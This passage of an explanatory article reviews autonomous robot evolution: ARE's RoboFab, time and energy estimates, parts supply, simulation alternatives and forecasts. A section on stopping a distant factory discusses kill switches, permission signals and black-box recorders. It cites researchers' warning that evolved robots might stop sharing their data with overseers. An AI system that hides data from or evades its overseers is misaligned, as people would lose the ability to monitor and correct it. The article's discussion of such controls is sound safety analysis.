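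The designers gave every skeleton a ring around the head so that organs always had somewhere to attach. This left so little room for anything else that evolution kept producing flat, ring-shaped robots. There were a few inventive exceptions. One robot had a wedge-shaped skeleton that let it slide around the corners of obstacles without sensing them. Another had two wheels on one side and four casters on the other, and drove straight only because the casters caught in the gaps between the floor tiles. It had adapted to its surroundings, but it would not drive straight on a smooth floor.

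Small design decisions could influence evolution too. Hale, Angus and colleagues report in *Hardware Design for Autonomous Robot Evolution* that their simulated robots had fewer wheels than other organs. The clip on the wheel organ stuck out at a right angle, so wheels often collided with the skeleton and the program discarded them. After the team moved the clip, wheels became more common.

The team tried two ways of limiting evolution to robots that RoboFab could build. The first gave unbuildable robots the lowest possible fitness, which eliminated many family lines and left the population less varied. The second repaired each design before construction, for example by removing loose pieces of plastic. This preserved more variety, but a small change to the genotype might have no effect on the body or a very large one, which made it hard to improve a good robot gradually.

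These findings complicate Eiben's idea of second-order engineering. The designers did not have to choose a body, but their choices of printer, clips, cables and battery ruled out many bodies before evolution began. Angus and colleagues recommend giving evolution the most freedom in the features that matter most for the task.

### What happened to the nuclear test?

ARE appears never to have published a report of the test in the nuclear mock-up. In July 2023, after the funding had ended, the team showed its robots in an online event. The University of York's announcement, *YorRobots' ARE (Autonomous Robotics Evolution) Project* (2023), advertised evolved robots "operating in a real environment" but did not mention a nuclear plant. The project's five leaders looked back on its 2022 workshop in an editorial, Tyrrell, Hart, Winfield and colleagues' *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired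 robotics workshop* (2024). They highlighted the findings about hardware limits and reported no nuclear test.

The team may have run the test without publishing it, but the robots it described were not equipped for the task. Hale, Angus and colleagues had reduced practical jobs such as collecting samples to the abilities to find a way through a maze and move toward an infrared beacon. Angus and colleagues list no thermometer or gripper among the robots' organs.

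## Could robots be evolved at a remote site in practice?

ARE evolved its 20 physical robots in a laboratory, where people could watch the fabricator and replace broken parts. On a seafloor or another planet, the system would have to operate without human help, possibly for years. Eiben and other researchers in the field have raised most of the doubts about whether this could work, starting with how long it would take.

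### How long would evolution take?

Eiben makes a rough estimate in *Real-World Robot Evolution*. He assumes that a factory needs 12 hours to make a robot, 10 seconds to load a controller and one minute to test it. Making N robots and testing one controller on each then takes

T = N × (12 hours + 70 seconds)

For 1,000 robots, this comes to about 501 days. Testing 1,000 controllers on an existing robot takes 1,000 × 70 seconds, or about 19 hours. One new robot therefore takes as long as about 600 new controllers.

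ARE's figures give a similar result. At RoboFab's expected rate of ten robots a week, building 1,000 robots would take 100 weeks, almost two years. A fabricator that ran day and night at RoboFab's speed of about four and a half hours per robot could finish in about 27 weeks, but only if it never stopped for a fault.

The number of robots evolution needs depends on the task. Brodbeck's group used 100 per run for machines that only had to move. Luo and colleagues used about 800 simulated robots, which had to reach targets on changing ground. ARE's engineers expect complex tasks to require far more than 100 robots but consider 1,000 impractical for a laboratory.

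### Can evolution manage with fewer robots?

Eiben's main answer is infant learning, because trying another controller takes much less time than making another robot. If each of the 1,000 robots tried 100 controllers instead of one, the total time would rise from 501 days to about 581. Learning would therefore save time only if evolution then needed at least 14 percent fewer robots.

Simulations suggest that evolution can need far fewer robots when each robot learns. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, evolved modular robots to move as far as possible over rough ground. Each generation contained 200 new robots. In some populations every robot tried 30 controllers, while in others each used only the one it inherited. When the best robots could survive from one generation to the next,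 the learning populations reached an average best score of 12.77 after 166 generations, against 8.81 without learning.

The populations without learning needed about 2,500 generations to catch up. In a simulator this hardly matters, since they ran no more tests in total than the others, but with physical robots it would mean building 500,000 robots instead of about 33,000. Even the smaller number would take more than 60 years at ten robots a week. De Bruin and colleagues were not trying to use fewer robots, so a real project could surely manage with less than that, but their experiment shows that the usual methods need far more robots than a factory can supply.

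Part of the learning populations' lead also came from better controllers rather than better bodies. At the end of the 166 generations, de Bruin and colleagues gave 500 trials to each of the robots that had evolved without learning. Their best score rose to 11.10, which closed more than half of the gap with the learning populations.

A different algorithm can also save time. *Out of Time* (2022) compared three methods for evolving robots made of modules that snap together with magnets. The experiments ran in a simulator, but each method's 48-hour limit included the time a person or robot arm would need to put each robot together and take it apart. A standard genetic algorithm, which assembles every candidate from scratch, did worst. Testing several controllers on each body improved its results. The best method changed a robot by a module or so at a time and tested each version before moving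 on to the next robot, so it spent less time on assembly. Its lead grew when assembly was slower.

ARE could not easily have used this method, because changing one of its printed skeletons means printing another. A robot that can adjust its own body can change shape without new construction. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, evolved a four-legged robot with legs of adjustable length. However, such a robot can evolve longer or shorter legs but not wheels.

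Eiben also proposes "genotype filters", which reject bad designs before the factory builds them. A filter can reject a design that the printer cannot make or that has no motors or battery. This saves the 12 hours that a useless robot would take, but it does not show which of the remaining designs will do well. ARE used simulation for that, and built only 20 of the 2,000 simulated designs. Eiben lists human help as another way to speed up evolution, but autonomous on-site evolution (Type 4) would have to do without it.

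### How much energy would it use?

Winfield raised the "often overlooked challenge" of energy in Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015). He had estimated the cost a year earlier, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, with the formula

E = gpe

where g is the number of generations, p is the population size and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. Evolving a simple controller for an existing robot might take 1,000 generations of 100 individuals. Winfield estimates that a workstation could do this in 10 hours with about 9,000 kilojoules, or 2.5 kilowatt-hours. That is only 90 joules per test.

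Evolving bodies takes more computation. Winfield cites a simulation by Joshua Auerbach and Josh Bongard that used 100 CPU-years on a supercomputing cluster to evolve simple virtual creatures that could cross icy ridges. A fabricator on another planet would have trouble supplying that much computing power while also running its printers and charging its robots, though computers on Earth could do some of the work.

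In *Estimating the energy cost of evolution* (2014), Winfield estimates that evolving human-equivalent AI would take 100,000 exajoules, about 200 years of humanity's energy use. A robot that maps a cave needs far less intelligence than a human. But Winfield also argues that robots much more complex than today's will have to evolve alongside other artificial species, which would multiply the energy required. Energy may therefore limit how sophisticated evolved robots can become, even if there is enough to evolve simple ones.

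### Where would the parts come from?

A remote fabricator would have to bring a stock of the organs it cannot print, such as motors and processors, which Eiben calls an organ bank. The fabricator could reuse organs, but they wear out. If motors broke as often as they did in the Robot Baby project, at 1.5 per learning run, raising 1,000 robots would use up about 1,500 motors.

Recycling also requires getting the robots back. In *AutoFac* (2021), Geoff Nitschke and David Howard propose a factory like the one Nitschke later described with Eiben, and expect its robots to return for recycling when they finish their tasks. If a robot falls into a crevasse, its motors are lost too. Evolution tends to produce many failures, particularly in early generations, and in rough terrain these robots are the least likely to return.

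With current technology, the local soil and gases that Eiben proposes to use could at best supply material for the robots' skeletons. Nitschke and Howard hope to print more of the robot, and point to research on printable batteries, circuits and sensors, self-healing soft materials, and flat sheets that fold into robots. They concede that folded robots may be too fragile for direct contact with the environment. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues also expect printers to be able to make processors, batteries, sensors and motors soon. Until then, the stock of parts shipped to the site determines how long evolution can continue.

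The fabricator can also fail, as RoboFab did in 9 of 20 assemblies. Even the 95 percent success rate of Brodbeck's much simpler system would mean about 50 faults in 1,000 robots. Someone in a laboratory can clear a jam in minutes, but on another planet a single jam could end the mission unless the fabricator or remote operators could clear it.

### Could people stop a distant factory?

For safety, Eiben limits reproduction to one or at most a few Robot Fabricators, because robots that laid eggs or assembled their own offspring could reproduce anywhere. He describes the fabricator as "a single point of failure" for the robots and "a safety switch" for people. At a remote site, the mission also depends on the fabricator, so its failure would be a problem for people too.

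Yet Eiben also values Type 4 evolution because it works "without direct human oversight". These two aims are compatible if people can stop the system without constantly supervising it. Distance alone is not a serious obstacle, because a radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, while RoboFab needs hours to make one robot. Stopping the system in a cave or on the seafloor could be harder, because rock and water block radio signals. Designers could make the fabricator stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. This would keep people in control, but a broken antenna, like a broken printer, would then end evolution.

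A stop switch also helps only if someone knows when to use it. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues want people to monitor how many robots the center makes and what kind, test new robots before release, and predict how the robots will evolve. They say that predicting the evolution of real robots is "currently beyond reach". They also warn that robots might evolve to stop sharing their data. To prevent this, they propose a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box, but at a remote site someone would have to recover the recorder or receive its data.

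The ethics paper uses a standard called "meaningful human control". It requires the robots to behave in line with human interests, and at least one person to understand how the process works and why it matters morally. Nobody has to steer the system directly. Eiben and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second condition, so by their standard a working switch would be necessary but not sufficient.

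The switch also leaves existing robots running. If a population had evolved to strip insulation from cables, shutting down the fabricator would prevent new robots, but the existing ones would keep stripping cables. This would matter more in a nuclear plant or a rain forest than on an uninhabited planet.

The shipped organ bank provides some extra protection. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues suggest making reproduction depend on an ingredient whose supply people control, and motors and processors from Earth would serve that purpose. Winfield similarly told Digital Trends that a finite stock gives the system "a built-in time limit". Robots that could make their own motors and processors from local materials would solve the supply problem, but this protection would be lost and they would be harder to control.

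### Would another approach work better?

Engineers design Mars rovers on Earth for the conditions they expect, and the rovers work without being evolved on Mars. Nitschke and Howard consider two designed alternatives to their factory. The first is a "swiss-army-knife robot" with many sensors and a reconfigurable body, which they object would be expensive, need intensive engineering and have no backup if it failed. The second is a swarm of robust soft robots, which would have backups but could not replace or improve themselves.

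The factory too would be expensive and hard to engineer, and losing it would stop production. But it could make a kind of robot that nobody had thought to send. This would be most useful on a long mission where conditions vary and the first robots perform badly. For a shorter mission, engineers could send a mixed group of designed robots and let them learn on site. Nitschke and Howard compare the options only in outline, without estimates of cost or reliability.

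The strongest competitor to Eiben's approach may be evolution in simulation. In September 2026, Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern University reported evolving robots that handle objects, in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*. They did not specify what a hand should look like, and a design could have up to five limbs and 25 joints. Their program trained a controller for each body in simulation and used the scores to choose further designs. The team then 3D-printed the parts of the best robots, added motors and tested them without further training.

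The best rotator used two limbs to turn an object resting on its base. It turned varied, unfamiliar objects at an average of 1.39 radians per second, or one full turn about every 4.5 seconds. The best earlier optimized design reached 0.74 radians per second. A human-like hand designed by engineers could not turn any of the unfamiliar objects after the same training. Another evolved robot picked up objects in eight out of ten attempts on average. Of 24 unfamiliar objects, the only one it never picked up was the heaviest, a 687-gram container of salt.

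These results support Eiben's view that evolution can find useful bodies that engineers would miss, but they weaken his case for evolving robots in hardware. Guo and colleagues write that without simulation, evolution is "prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots". Simulation also takes a lot of computation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, note that the program usually has to train a new controller for each design. But a simulator can train thousands of copies at once, and it needs no physical motors.

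A simulator needs a model of the place where the robot will work, and an unknown site has no such model. Guo and colleagues had a fairly easy case because their robots stayed in one spot and handled nearby objects whose physics the simulator could represent. Even so, the two-limbed robot turned objects at 3.66 radians per second in simulation, more than twice its real speed, although the real test used new objects. The gap between simulation and reality might be much larger for a robot crossing unexplored mud.

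Designers can reduce this problem by simulating many possible conditions instead of one. Guo and colleagues did this by randomly varying the simulated physics when they prepared their controllers for the real world. It works if the real conditions fall within the range the designers thought to include. Designers could also send a scout first, add its measurements to the simulator, evolve robots on Earth and send the best one. For Mars, this could be faster than evolving 1,000 physical robots on site, since the journey takes less than a year, though good launch dates come only about every 26 months.

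Nitschke and Howard would combine simulation and hardware, as ARE did, but with the simulator on site. The simulator would start from the factory's survey of its surroundings and improve as robots sent back data. This approach would need far fewer physical robots than evolution in hardware alone, and it could adapt to unexpected conditions without waiting for a delivery from Earth. It would still need a reliable fabricator and a supply of parts, which nobody has.

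### When might it happen?

In 2021 Eiben expected a fabricator, a training facility and a test arena to be working together within five to ten years. That same year, he and his co-authors wrote in the ethics paper that the first robots to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously would probably arrive within a decade.

Winfield was more optimistic about ARE. While the team was still building RoboFab, he told Digital Trends that he hoped to "press the start button" within about a year and watch the whole process run automatically. ARE later took physical robots through four rounds of construction, learning and selection, but its fabricator still needed supervision when the team described it in 2024. As of December 2026, no group appears to have reported the integrated facility that Eiben expected, although his forecast has five years left.

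Matt Hale's estimate of "several decades" is compatible with Eiben's forecast because it concerned a harder goal, a fully autonomous system that evolves robots for a real-world task. A laboratory could integrate the three parts by 2031 and still need technicians to clear jams and restock motors, and a remote site would have no technicians.
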